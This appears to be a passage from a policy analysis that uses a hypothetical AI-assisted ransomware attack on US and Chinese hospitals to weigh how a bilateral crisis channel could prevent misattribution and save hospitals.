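| Hours after the first attack | Sender | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Washington | Five hospitals are down. An AI agent may be involved, and we do not know who is responsible. We attach the digital fingerprints of the malicious files. Please preserve the records of three servers in China. |
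| 3½ | Beijing | Received. We are checking. |
| 6 | Beijing | Our hospitals are failing too, and the files match yours. Some commands came from servers in Ohio. |
| 7 | Washington | Received. We are preserving the Ohio records. This appears to be criminal. |
| 10 | Beijing | We have frozen the three servers and copied their contents. Our agencies report no involvement. |
| 14 | Washington | Police will shut down the gang's payment site at 11 p.m. our time. They will not touch any Chinese network. |
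| 24 | Both | Our police contacts will take over. |

The officials do not need to trust each other much, because they exchange facts that both can check with their own hospitals, and each learns early that the other's country is also a victim.

In the second version, the channel exists but has no definitions and no duty officers. At hour 3, American officials are still debating whether ransomware counts as an AI incident. At hour 5, a Treasury official calls He's office, where it is 2 a.m., and leaves a message with an aide who has no authority to answer. The first Chinese hospital fails in the same hour. By hour 7, Chinese investigators have traced commands to Ohio, and China's minister of state security has already called American models a danger to the country's infrastructure. At hour 9, American television reports that Chinese AI is attacking hospitals.

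At hour 11, American agents disable the gang's servers in China without telling Beijing. Such an operation is plausible, since the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) announced a programme of law enforcement cyber operations against criminal groups abroad. Chinese investigators find American government hackers in a Chinese data centre while Chinese hospitals are failing. Beijing's first message, at hour 16, is a protest. Washington, which had asked for help, takes it as a sign of guilt.

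### Where a crime could look like a state attack

The model could mislead the American investigators, because its Chinese origin reveals almost nothing about who used it. The servers could mislead both sides, since anybody can rent one. Misreading the police operation is the most dangerous of these mistakes, because the hackers in the data centre really do work for the American government. Jiang adds that one country's automated defences could respond to suspicious activity and the other country could mistake the response for an attack.

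A denial alone would not clear this up. Suppose American analysts think there is a 30% chance that Beijing ordered the attack. An innocent government would deny it in, say, 95% of such cases and a guilty one in 90%, so a denial lowers the chance only to 29%. Matching files from Chinese hospitals that were also hit are much better evidence. If an innocent government would send them in 80% of cases and a guilty one in 10%, the chance falls to 5%.

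The channel would not expose a government that attacked and hid behind a gang, especially one willing to fake evidence. It would have limited use against a state proxy, because the sponsor could acknowledge every message on time and do nothing. It also could not stop the first break-ins, which happen before anyone has something to report.

### Calming a crisis and reducing crime

The channel's main benefit would be to keep the two governments from blaming each other. It could do so even if the gang disabled every hospital on its list and the police caught nobody. The size of this benefit is hard to judge, because no ransomware attack is known to have brought two great powers close to war. The stakes would be higher if the gang's agents strayed into a network that the military also used. Al-Sayed warns that an attack on entangled military and nuclear command systems could lead to nuclear escalation.

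The channel helps less against the crime itself, and how much it helps depends on what people do after the warning. In the example, suppose Beijing passes the American warning to its hospitals shortly after hour 8, when four have already failed, and half of the other 16 protect themselves. That saves eight hospitals. Without the warning, Chinese investigators might need until just after hour 16 to work out what to tell hospitals. Twelve would have failed by then, and if half of the remaining eight protected themselves, four would be saved. The channel therefore saves four more Chinese hospitals. It does less for the American hospitals because the gang attacked them first, though the frozen servers may help investigators find the gang.

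Withdrawing the model would help only if it were hosted. Here the gang has its own copy, so removing the Chinese developer's download page would inconvenience only people who don't yet have one.

To stop this gang from attacking again, police would have to arrest its members or seize its money. The channel can give police preserved server records and a named contact in the other capital within a day, which might otherwise take weeks of formal requests. But the gang lives in a third country, so the arrests depend on a government that is not part of the channel.
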